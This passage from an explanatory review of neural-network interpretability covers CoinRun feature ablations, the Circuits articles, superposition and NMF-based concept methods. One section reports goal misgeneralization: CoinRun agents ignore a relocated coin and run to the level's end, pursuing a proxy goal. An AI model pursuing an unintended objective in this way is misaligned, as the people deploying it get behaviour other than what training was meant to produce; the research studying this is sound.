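They used dataset examples instead. For each direction, they collected the patches of real frames that activated it most strongly and wrote a label by hand. These examples show only the strongest responses, so they can miss a second meaning. When they looked for the strongest response at each position separately, they found that the coin direction also responded to the speed square in the top left corner when the agent was running right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so the two never appear in the same position.

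By laying these features over a recording of the game, the authors could often explain the agent's mistakes. The agent fails about 1 level in 200. In one failure, an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the agent, which has no memory, drifted too far towards the buzzsaw. In another case, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, looked like a coin. Elsewhere, it fell from 94% to 85% when the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. The authors picked the failure examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often such explanations succeed.

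### Removing a feature from the network

A stronger check was to edit the network. If a direction v really carries information about buzzsaws, an agent that cannot use v should run into more of them. The matrix

$$P = I - \frac{1}{\lVert v \rVert^{2}}\, v v^{\top}$$

removes from any activation vector the part that points along v. For the activation vector (3, 4) and the direction (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), the same as silencing the first neuron. For the direction (0.8, 0.6), it is (−0.84, 1.12), so removing a mixed direction changes both neurons. Hilton and colleagues multiplied the weights of the next convolutional layer by P, which made the change permanent, and tested each agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels failed, by cause.

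| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving-enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit greatly increased the intended kind of failure and left the others about the same, except that removing the direction for left-moving enemies also raised failures from right-moving ones, from about 12 levels to 97. The article reports no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, but notes that enemies can change direction. The agent might fail to detect an enemy coming from the right and hit it after it turns around, which would explain the increase, though the article doesn't test this.

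This is better evidence than anything in the 2018 article, which based its case for the groups on its authors' experience. It also goes further than the atlas's baseball patch, which changed the photograph but did not show which neurons were responsible.

The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws, as the last row of the table shows. An agent that couldn't see buzzsaws would fail about 32% of levels because of them. The edited agent failed about 13% this way, so the edit went only about two fifths of the way from the original agent to a blind one. Repeating the procedure raised this to around half, but going further impaired the agent's other abilities. The network therefore has ways of detecting buzzsaws besides the feature labelled "buzzsaw obstacle".

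### Mostly single neurons after all

The article mentions that its factorized directions were "close to one-hot", meaning that each put nearly all its weight on a single neuron, although the method could have combined several. Removing the buzzsaw direction was therefore roughly the same as cutting one neuron's connections to the next layer.

NMF does not force this result. Neurons that regularly fire together at the same positions tend to end up in one group, like the neurons for ears and texture in the earlier example of a dog on grass. In the CoinRun agent, however, attribution was very concentrated. In one frame, ten pairs of a position and a feature accounted for more than 80% of the total. If only one neuron mattered at each position, the best factorization into four features would keep just the four neurons with the largest sums of squared attributions, and the agent appears to be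 close to that case.

A plain list of neurons ranked by attribution might thus have produced nearly the same display. The factorization still helped find the few neurons that mattered, and it would have shown a combination of neurons if one had been important. But the edits, the strongest evidence in this line of work that factorized features are real, are mainly evidence about individual neurons. They are also weak evidence about a layer such as mixed4d, whose 528 neurons are used to distinguish a thousand classes of photographs. A layer with 32 neurons and a handful of objects to detect may not have had to use the same neuron for more than one object.

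Studies of other game-playing networks also found interpretable single neurons. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. By eye, they found that 11 of the 128 neurons in one layer tracked the cheese. Raising one neuron's activation at one position, a single number out of 32,768, often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than editing all 11 neurons, so this network too had mechanisms that the researchers had not found. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found neurons that store planned moves in an agent for the box-pushing game Sokoban. A high activation at a square means that the agent will push a box from that square in the direction assigned to that neuron.

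Grouping could still help with the maze result, where eleven neurons follow the same object and are tedious to study one by one. A factorization might well merge them, since they are active at the same positions.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarises a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, studies an agent that collects three coloured keys and a gem. The agent's network has five convolutional layers, following Hilton and colleagues. In the first layer, some neurons specialised in one kind of object. In later layers, individual neurons responded to all four objects, but with different strengths. The thesis also used sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express activations using a larger set of learned directions. In those later layers, the directions were no more specialised than the neurons. Most of the results come from one saved version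 of one network, so they may not generalise.

### More levels, clearer features

Hilton and colleagues could interpret the features only if the agent had trained on many different levels. In an agent trained on just 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained, and the features responded to irrelevant background objects.

This led to the diversity hypothesis, which is that a network usually develops readable features at a given level, such as textures or whole objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun randomizes the layout of objects, and the readable features were for objects. The game has only a few visual patterns and a few simple rules, and the layers below and above the object features were much harder to read.

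To measure the effect, they chose seven different numbers of levels and trained two agents for each. Two researchers independently rated eight features per agent. The figures below are averages over each pair of agents, and the ratings are also averaged over both researchers.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
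| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is large, but the ratings are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The authors admit that the raters were not completely blind, because they could partly infer the number of levels from the smoothness of the value estimate. The raters also stopped once they thought the trend was clear, which introduces selection bias. The authors call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

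Another problem is that the scoring rule partly measures whether the agent plays for good reasons, and one would expect those reasons to improve with more levels anyway. A feature scored well if it focused consistently on the same objects and its attribution made sense, but the authors did not count reliance on background objects as sensible. A network that consistently used a background object could therefore get a low score even if a reader understood exactly what it was doing.

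The optimized pictures also complicate the hypothesis, because they remained unreadable even though randomly generated artwork made the frames more varied. The authors suggest that one may have to judge diversity by what the task requires of the network.

### The coin or the end of the level

The display labels one feature "coin" and shows it contributing positively to the value function. This suggests but does not prove that the agent is trying to get the coin.

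In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained their own agents on CoinRun and then tested them with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so going for the coin and going right earned the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result.

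The published *Distill* agent also ignored a moved coin when jbkjr and Langosco (2021) tested it, according to a footnote in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, their blog post about the same experiments. They then applied the *Distill* article's tools to levels with moved coins. The value function generally no longer gave the coin any positive attribution. A new factorization produced several features that mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground, where the original had one clear coin feature. They considered this somewhat inconclusive. In one run they followed from start to finish, the value estimate rose far more as the agent neared the end wall than it did for the coin.

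Jacob Hilton, lead author of the *Distill* article, replied under the post that there was "no doubt" that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he had reservations about the interpretability experiments. The published model had learned on an older version of CoinRun that included grey speed squares, which were missing from the new levels. jbkjr and Langosco had also used the new levels both to choose the directions and to compute the attributions, so a coin direction might still exist but have too little attribution for the factorization to select it. Hilton added that coins can appear in most of a feature's examples even if the feature gives them only a little weight, because the examples show the most extreme responses. The article's "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" feature has buzzsaws in every example, yet it often fires for platforms without buzzsaws.

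A later version of Koch and colleagues' paper tested the value function more thoroughly. Across 950 images from different stages of a level, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the value estimate, which was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. The researchers also made the end wall passable. The value function was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The value function had learned to favour the wall, while the policy had learned to move right, so even a perfect reading of the value function would have given the wrong goal for the agent. The two can differ because the agent doesn't use the value estimate to choose its actions.

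Despite these results, the *Distill* article may have labelled its coin feature correctly. The yellow-brown shape that raised the value estimate looked like a coin and was next to a wall, where coins always were in training. The network may detect coins mainly next to walls, and jbkjr and Langosco also thought its coin detection depended on context.

*Understanding RL Vision* had already described the underlying difficulty while discussing attributions with unexpected signs. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for each, or 3% for the coin and −1% for the wall, with much the same effect. Attributions on ordinary levels show which division the network uses, but not what the agent will do when the coin and the wall are in different places. The researchers found that out by moving the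 coin; factorizing better or choosing a different unit would not have shown it.

Koch and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% to 11% of the training levels and found that agents ignored it less often as the percentage rose. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *200 COP in MI*, a list of research problems in interpretability, includes the open question of whether anyone could have predicted the original failure from the network's features.

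## Why the Circuits articles went back to single neurons

A display of features shows what a network responds to, but not how it computes those responses. In 2020, several of the people who developed neuron groups and atlases began to investigate that computation. The Circuits articles study it through the weights, the learned numbers that connect one layer to the next.

The Circuits articles kept the idea of a direction. *Zoom In* defines features as directions, and its glossary cites both earlier *Distill* articles for intuition about what a direction is. An activation atlas appears beside the article's three main claims. But the glossary also describes features as "often simply individual neurons", and nearly all the examples are single neurons, such as detectors for curves and dog heads. The argument uses neither neuron groups fitted to one photograph nor activations averaged over many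 photographs.

In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reasons that one should first understand all the neurons and then the weights that connect them. A weight of 0.8 between two neurons means little to someone who doesn't know what either neuron detects. At the time of the talk, the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well.

This work also requires a unit that stays the same from one photograph to the next, such as a neuron, rather than a neuron group, which changes. To test a curve detector, Olah and colleagues rotated photographs that excited it and saw its response weaken as the detector for the next orientation responded more strongly. They also set the weights of an artificial curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

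In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022), Olah added a reason that applies to atlases, though he doesn't name them. He writes that he was once "personally quite invested" in trying to understand networks by studying only the inputs that occur in practice. He came to think that even ordinary photographs vary in too many ways for this to work, since almost any object can enter the picture from any side. An atlas would need a cell for every combination, whereas the weights are a finite description of what the network does with any input.

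### What the activation function does to a mixed direction

Each neuron multiplies the activations of the previous layer by its weights and adds up the results. It then applies an activation function, in InceptionV1 the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_i) = \max(0, z_i), \qquad z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j + b_i$$

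Here x holds the activations of the previous layer, W the weights, and b a constant for each neuron.

Neurons are no different from other directions in the weighted sum. The weight between a direction u in the earlier layer and a direction v in the later one is v · Wu, and the glossary of *Zoom In* allows for such connections. The ReLU makes neurons special because it acts on each of them separately.

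The table shows, for three inputs, how the ReLU affects an ear neuron and a mixed direction. The mixed direction is (0.6, 0.8), which combines the ear neuron with a fur neuron.

| Ear and fur before the ReLU | Ear and fur after | Ear neuron, before and after | Mixed direction, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 3 → 3 | 2.6 → 2.6 |
| (3, −4) | (3, 0) | 3 → 3 | −1.4 → 1.8 |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | −1 → 0 | −1.4 → 0 |

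The ear neuron's activation depends only on its own input, so an input of 3 always gives an activation of 3. The mixed direction has no activation function of its own. Its value is −1.4 in both of the last two rows, but it becomes 1.8 in one and 0 in the other, so predicting the result requires the inputs to the two neurons.

In a layer without an activation function, the neurons' own axes would not be special. One could rotate the layer's activations, reverse the rotation in the next set of weights, and get the same outputs, even though every neuron would then represent something different. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses the term "privileged basis" for cases where something about the architecture makes the neurons' axes special.

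*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) shows that only two kinds of invertible linear change made before a ReLU can be cancelled by a linear change after it: reordering the neurons and multiplying each one by a positive number. For example, doubling a neuron's input doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. A rotation that mixes neurons can't be cancelled like this. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the result classical and adds that GELU and SiLU, two smoother activation functions, allow only the reordering.

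The proof concerns what a network could compute. Finding out where training puts its features takes experiments, and Godfrey and colleagues ran several. In one, they trained a small network on photographs, altered a layer just before its ReLU, froze everything up to that point and retrained the rest. The network recovered much better when they reordered and rescaled the neurons than when they applied a random rotation.

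Another of their experiments tested interpretability more directly. They counted how many units in a layer matched a concept from a fixed list, then rotated the layer and counted again. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the count fell as the directions moved away from the neurons. It didn't fall in a version with no ReLU on the layer's output, and it rose in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function there. This is decent evidence that the ReLU makes neurons more readable than other directions. But the networks without it had far fewer matching units at every rotation, so the neurons seem to have lost their advantage because they became less readable, not because other directions improved.

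Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, built activation functions that act along directions other than the neurons, for instance 48 directions in a layer of 24 neurons, and trained networks with them to compress and rebuild images. After training, the activations clustered around the new directions and showed no alignment with the neurons. The networks were small and the activation function was not a ReLU, and activations can cluster around a direction without that direction meaning anything to a person. Still, Bird changed the suspected cause and found that the effect moved with it, which few studies in this area have done. Activation functions aren't the only possible cause. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, provisionally blame Adam, a common training algorithm, for special axes in a part of language models where no activation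 function acts.

Olah compares the effect to computer memory. A processor's instructions work on whole bytes, which encourages programmers to keep related information in one byte instead of scattering it over unrelated bits. Similarly, a ReLU makes it convenient, but not necessary, for a network to give a feature its own neuron.

### Factorization applied to weights

The Circuits articles kept matrix factorization as a way to summarise weights. The best example is its use on a family of fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, as at the edge of a sharp object against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes these neurons, and *Visualizing Weights*, published eight days later, uses them to explain the method.

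Each detector has a weight for every neuron in an earlier layer at every position in a small window. For six of the detectors, the factorization approximates all these weights with two factors:

$$W_{npj} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{2} S_{npk}\, C_{kj}, \qquad C_{kj} \ge 0$$

Here n is the detector, p is the position in its window and j is the earlier neuron. The channel factor C measures how much each earlier neuron belongs to a factor, as in a neuron group, so it can't be negative. The spatial factor S can have either sign, because the same texture excites a detector on one side and inhibits it on the other. This is called one-sided NMF.

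In a small example, the earlier layer has two neurons for fine texture and one for smooth texture. A detector has weights of (2, 1, −3) on the left of its window and (−2, −1, 3) on the right. The channel factors (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3) reproduce these weights exactly, with spatial strengths of 1 and −1 on the left and −1 and 1 on the right. A detector turned by 90 degrees would use the same two factors, but their strengths would differ between top and bottom instead of left and right.

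The real factorization gave a similar result. Feature visualization showed a generic fine texture for one factor and a generic smooth texture for the other, so they are called the HF-factor and the LF-factor, for high and low frequency. The table lists the five largest neuron weights in each factor, for the two layers before mixed3a.

| Layer | HF-factor | LF-factor |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 |
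| conv2d1 | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 |

These factors each combine several neurons, unlike the directions in the CoinRun agent, which are nearly single neurons. In conv2d2, the fifth neuron has 59% of the first neuron's weight in the HF-factor and 77% in the LF-factor.

"High-Low Frequency Detectors" also tested the factors on artificial textures of different frequencies, turned to different angles, as a check beyond the factors' pictures. The HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones, mostly regardless of the angle. Factorizing the weights of similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a ResNet gave the same pair of factors. This matters because a narrow layer between conv2d2 and mixed3a may partly explain why InceptionV1's factors are so clean. That layer already squeezes the connections through a few channels, much as a factorization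 does. The two factors don't describe the spatial structure of one contributing neuron, conv2d2 181, which detects contrasts of texture.

Another reason the method finds two factors is that it doesn't allow channel factors to be negative. In the tiny example, the single direction (2, 1, −3) would rebuild all the weights if negative values were allowed. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that the real factors are very close to symmetric, with one inhibiting wherever the other excites, so a method that allowed negative numbers might find mainly one direction, fine minus smooth. Two factors are easier to read, and each has a sensible picture, but they don't show that the network contains exactly two distinct features here.

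The researchers first found the family by looking at neurons one at a time, and they saw the same two clusters of inputs recur in the raw weights before they applied the factorization. The factorization confirmed the clusters and represented them compactly.

Other displays in *Visualizing Weights* also adapt methods from the 2018 article. One draws a picture for each position in a neuron's window, like an activation grid made from weights. For a car detector, the pictures show car windows above wheels. Another reduces a neuron's input weights to three factors and colours them red, green and blue, so a researcher can check many neurons quickly.

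### Three objections to factors

*Visualizing Weights* recommends factors for some purposes and then gives three reasons not to rely on them.

Factors can also be polysemantic. Many detectors of object boundaries in mixed3b take input from high-low frequency detectors and respond whichever side has the fine texture. A boundary detector uses detectors for fine-to-smooth and smooth-to-fine changes in the same way, so a basic factorization of its weights puts both kinds into one factor. NMF groups neurons that a later neuron uses in the same way, even if they detect different or opposite things.

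This shows only that replacing neurons with factors doesn't reliably get rid of polysemanticity. It isn't really an argument for neurons, since many of them are polysemantic too.

The next objection is that factors don't line up with activation functions, which makes the analysis messier. A factor works well for tracing its effect on the next layer. That layer begins with a weighted sum, so adding up the contributions of five fine-texture neurons separately gives the same result as computing their combined value first. Tracing how the network computes the factor is harder, because each of those five neurons has its own ReLU and the factor has none, so one has to break the factor back down into neurons.

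An analysis that ignores the ReLUs can miss an input's effect on a boundary detector. Suppose fine texture with a strength of 2 lies to the left of an edge. One high-low frequency detector has a weight of 1 for this texture and the mirror-image detector has a weight of −1, so they receive 2 and −2. After the ReLU their activations are 2 and 0, and a boundary detector that adds them gets 2. Multiplying the weights through both layers without the ReLU gives 2 − 2 = 0, so fine texture appears to have no effect on the boundary detector. *Visualizing Weights* found this cancellation for mixed3b 345.

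The last objection is that factors found for different neurons are hard to combine. Factorizing each neuron's inputs separately gives each neuron its own set of directions for describing the same earlier layer. Twenty neurons with two factors each could need forty directions, and a factor in one diagram would have no counterpart in the next. According to the article, there is no easy way to build a larger picture of the network from these factors without converting them back to neurons. Neuron groups have the same problem, because each photograph is factorized separately and gets its own groups.

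This objection is serious for anyone trying to describe a whole network, but it doesn't apply to every factorization. For example, the six high-low frequency detectors share one pair of factors, and one could in principle choose a single set of directions for an entire layer. The objection from activation functions would remain, as would the question of whether the network's features lie along neurons.

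### A car stored among dogs

Olah and colleagues had already found a feature that does not stay in a single neuron. Mixed4c has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The weights to the next layer spread this car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of concentrating it in another car neuron, as one would expect. This is the article's main example of superposition, which the researchers argue frees neurons for other uses. Later layers can still separate the two features as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

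The example is persuasive because a clean car detector comes first, which shows that the network can separate cars from dogs. But this is only one circuit, and the idea that the network mixes them later to save neurons was a conjecture in 2020.

Two neurons can represent three features. For example, a spaniel might produce the activations (1, 0), a husky (0, 1) and a car (1, 1). The next layer can detect the car with ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1), which is 1 for the car and 0 for either dog. It can detect the spaniel with ReLU(a₁ − a₂) and the husky with ReLU(a₂ − a₁), each of which is 1 for its own breed and 0 for the other breed and the car. The scheme fails only if a spaniel and a husky appear at the same position, because their activations add up to (1, 1), the same as a car's.

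*Toy Models of Superposition* describes networks that learned to do this by themselves. The researchers trained tiny networks with five hidden neurons to store and rebuild ten artificial features. When the features were often present, the most important ones had their own neurons. As the features became rarer, and so less likely to interfere with each other, more neurons came to serve several features. One network could contain both dedicated and shared neurons. The researchers picked the best of 1,000 training runs for each setting. Because this network had little real use for its hidden ReLUs, they repeated the experiment with one that had to compute absolute values. With 100 features and 40 neurons, it showed the same shift. The activation function therefore does favour giving features their own neurons, but a large enough gain from sharing neurons can outweigh this effect.

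Superposition is a problem for factorization as well as for neurons. Applied to the spaniel, the husky and the car, NMF with two groups finds (1, 0) and (0, 1) and represents the car as a spaniel plus a husky. It reconstructs all the activations perfectly, so the missing feature can't be detected from the error. A factorization with r factors supplies r directions, and the one for the dog-and-cat photograph had six factors for a layer of 528 neurons. If a layer has more features than neurons, a factorization with fewer factors than neurons can't give each feature its own factor. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, conclude that under superposition it is a mistake to look for an interpretable basis (a set of directions no larger than the number of neurons), because none exists.

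Asking for a third factor doesn't help by itself. Two factors already fit perfectly, so adding (1, 1) reduces the squared error no more than adding any other direction would. The factorization needs a further requirement, such as using as few factors as possible at each position, which favors (1, 1) because the car then takes one factor instead of two. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains that this preference for few active features is the only thing that makes the larger problem solvable, and that it underlies the sparse autoencoders used in the paper. Their method is still a matrix factorization in the broad sense, but with more directions than neurons.

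Groups fitted to a single photograph can isolate a feature that no single neuron identifies. If the photograph contains a car and no dogs, every activation vector is a multiple of (1, 1), and a single group matches the car exactly, though neither neuron alone would have indicated a car. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports a similar effect in small networks, where co-occurring features often had perpendicular directions and so didn't interfere. A layer may therefore be readable on a narrow set of inputs even when it isn't readable as a whole. But the paper considers such local descriptions insufficient for claims about a network's behaviour on all inputs.

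A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as the title of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests. If a layer of two neurons stores two features, along (2, 1) and (1, 2), both neurons respond to both features, but two dimensions are enough for two features. Two factors could then match the features exactly, although (1, 0) and (0, 1) would reconstruct the activations just as well. Whether factors can improve on neurons in a real layer depends a good deal on whether the layer has superposition, which can't be determined from the neurons' mixed responses alone.

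Olah and colleagues knew that studying single neurons had drawbacks. They point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections that can't be considered separately. In his 2020 talk, Olah also asked whether networks contain "hidden features" that nobody notices because they are always small parts of many neurons. InceptionV1 seems to have some. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors that fill gaps in the network's best-studied family of neurons.

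## Factors shared across many images and chess positions

Researchers can test the same neuron group on new inputs if they fit one set of groups to many inputs at once, as Hilton and colleagues did with frames from CoinRun. Other researchers have done this with photographs and chess positions. Some have also tested whether people understand the shared factors and whether the network's answers depend on them.

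### One matrix for many photographs

The activations of mixed4d for one photograph form a matrix with 196 rows and 528 columns. To factorize 1,000 photographs together, the code stacks their matrices on top of each other. The number of columns stays at 528 because every photograph uses the same neurons. With six factors, the matrices have the following shapes.

| | Activations | Heat maps | Channel factors |
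|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 196 × 528 | 196 × 6 | 6 × 528 |
| 1,000 photographs, stacked | 196,000 × 528 | 196,000 × 6 | 6 × 528 |

Each factor now has 1,000 heat maps, one for each photograph, but only one channel factor. To find the factors in a new photograph, the code keeps the channel factors fixed and solves for the non-negative strengths that best rebuild the new activations. This is much easier than a full factorization because one of the two matrices is already known.

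Sharing factors across the photographs makes the reconstruction worse. The shared factorization uses about 1.2 million numbers, while factorizing the 1,000 photographs separately would take about 4.3 million. Each separate factorization could use the shared factors, so with the same number of factors, the best shared fit cannot be more accurate than the best separate fits.

Suppose a layer has neurons for fur, grass and water. A photograph of a dog on a lawn has activations of (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) at two positions, and one of a dog in the sea has (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2). Two groups can reconstruct the activations of either photograph exactly, but two shared groups can't reconstruct both. The best approximation keeps fur and either drops one of the other two features or blends them, which loses a quarter of the total squared activation. Adding a third shared group removes the error, and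 both photographs then use the same group for fur.

Stacking can also resolve questions that one photograph can't, such as whether grass and dog belong in the same group. A second photograph of an empty lawn shows grass without a dog. But adding photographs doesn't help if every one in the stack shows a dog on grass.

Plain NMF still needs activations that are never negative, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. *Building Blocks* and the studies below all used networks that meet this condition, but work on language models mostly uses a variant of NMF.

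### The same parts in different photographs

Collins and colleagues independently developed the stacked version in 2018, the same year *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* appeared. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed applying NMF to the activations of a trained network before. Their method, Deep Feature Factorization, uses the heat maps to find matching regions in a set of photographs.

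They tested it on five small sets of 5 to 41 photographs each, in which they had outlined the parts of the main object by hand. The network was VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier. For photographs of the pyramids, three factors separated the pyramids, the animals in front of them and the background. The overlap between the pyramid region and the hand-drawn outline was 55%, measured as the area they shared divided by the total area they covered. The overlap for the animals was 36%. ImageNet has no class for pyramids, so the network could group their parts without having been trained to classify them.

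The average overlap was highest with three to five factors, but this result depends as much on the outlines as on the network. With more factors, a leg might split into a thigh and an ankle, which had no outlines of their own.

A test on cows and horses gives better evidence that a factor keeps its meaning across images. Collins and colleagues named three factors for each animal after looking at only five of about 140 photographs, then measured how well the factors overlapped the actual body parts across the whole set. The overlap was 41% for cows' heads, close to the 42% of a method trained on labelled parts, but only 29% for horses' heads, where the trained method reached 47%.

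In another test, the method used a single factor to draw a box around the object shared by the photographs in each of 20 larger sets. It succeeded in 43% of photographs on average, compared with 42% for the best earlier method, but its success rate ranged from 79% for cats to 4% for chairs. All these tests measure whether a factor is active in the right place, so a factor could pass them even if the classifier made no use of it.

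### Testing the factors on people

In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) connected the factors to the classifier's answer. A concept activation vector is a direction that stands for something a person would recognise, such as stripes. Researchers first learned these directions from labelled examples. A later method, ACE, needed no labels because it cut photographs into segments and clustered the segments' activations with k-means. Zhang and colleagues replaced the clustering with NMF and called their method ICE.

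ICE stacks photographs from one class and factorizes the last convolutional layer. In many networks, the only steps after this layer are an average over all positions and a weighted sum, so the class score splits exactly into

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k} \bar{s}_k\,(h_k \cdot w) + \bar{u} \cdot w + b$$

where s̄ₖ is the average strength of factor k in the photograph, hₖ is its channel factor, w holds the class's weights, ū is the average of whatever the factors failed to rebuild, and b is a constant. The weight of a factor, hₖ · w, is the same in every photograph. The formula also gives the remainder its own term, so a reader can check how much of the score the factors leave out.

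Zhang and colleagues then compared NMF with k-means and principal component analysis (PCA). They rebuilt the activations using 5 to 50 components, passed them through the rest of the network and checked how closely the outputs matched the originals. PCA did best, NMF came close but fell further behind as the number of components grew, and k-means did worst.

People found the components from PCA much harder to use. In a study with 157 participants, each person saw a photograph with one region highlighted and chose which of five sets of example images showed the same concept. The table gives the share of correct answers. Guessing would give 20%.

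| Network and photographs | NMF | k-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF was significantly better than PCA in all three cases, but significantly better than k-means only for Inception-V3. This supports the claim that the non-negativity constraint makes groups more meaningful. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* made that claim without measuring it. The study made clear results more likely by using photographs in which the concept was strongly active and excluding participants who scored below 20%. The display also highlighted only high values, which may have put PCA at a disadvantage, since its components can be meaningful at both high and low values.

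Participants' confidence was a poor predictor of whether they had understood. On the first network, participants who saw the PCA components were 78% confident on average but were right only 38% of the time. Those who saw the NMF factors were no more confident.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the components depend on the choice of photographs by extracting them from different subsets of 1,000 images and matching them up. For ResNet-50, instability was 0.38 for PCA, 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for k-means, and relative reconstruction error was 0.54, 0.57 and 0.66 respectively. NMF's directions were therefore much more stable than PCA's, and its reconstructions were only slightly less accurate. The errors are large for all three methods, so the components could miss a lot.

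Because the factors are shared across photographs, Fel and colleagues could also sort a class's photographs by the factor that mattered most in each. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important factor in 90% of photographs. When the most important factor was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time.

### Following a factor into earlier layers

ICE requires the user to choose a layer, and the last layer may no longer separate some concepts. A classifier only has to tell classes apart, so its layers near the output tend to merge different things that belong to the same class. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by factorizing more than once.

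CRAFT starts with photographs that the network assigns to a class, correctly or not, because it is meant to explain the network rather than the labels. It takes random crops from them, runs each crop through the network and averages the crop's activations over all positions. These averages form one row of the matrix for each crop, and NMF finds the factors. If a factor is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest, records their activations in an earlier layer and factorizes those. The new factors are meant to be parts or varieties of the old one.

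Only the crops connect the two levels. The procedure does not check whether the network computes the later factor from the earlier ones. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* tried to capture that relationship by splitting activations according to their attributions.

Fel and colleagues ran two experiments on the recursion, with 36 machine learning experts and 37 lay people. In the first, participants saw five crops from the same class and had to find the one that belonged to a different factor. Experts succeeded 70% of the time with the original factors and 75% with the sub-factors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lay people improved from 61% to 67%, which was only just statistically significant. In the second experiment, participants saw a crop and decided whether it fitted better with examples of the original factor or of the sub-factor. Experts and lay people both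 chose the sub-factor about three quarters of the time. Some preference for the sub-factor is to be expected, since a crop will usually look more like a narrow group that contains it than like a broad one.

To measure how much a factor matters, CRAFT uses total Sobol indices, which come from the study of how uncertain inputs affect a model's output. It multiplies the strength of each factor by a random number between 0 and 1, many times over, and records the output Y. The index for factor k is

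$$S_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \text{all multipliers except } m_k)\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

The numerator is the variation that remains, on average, when only factor k's multiplier can change. If a score is the sum of an ear factor of strength 2 and a snout factor of strength 3, their indices are 4/13 and 9/13, or about 0.31 and 0.69. If the score is their product, each factor has an index of 4/7, or about 0.57. These add up to more than 1 because the interaction between the factors counts toward both indices. Sobol indices therefore handle joint effects more sensibly than a single gradient does, but they have no sign. A snout factor that lowered the score by 3 would have the same index as one that raised it by 3.

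The most useful test measured whether explanations help people predict the network's answers. Participants studied photographs with the network's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers for new photographs. The score is their accuracy divided by that of people who had no explanations, so a score above 1 is an improvement.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
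|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heat maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
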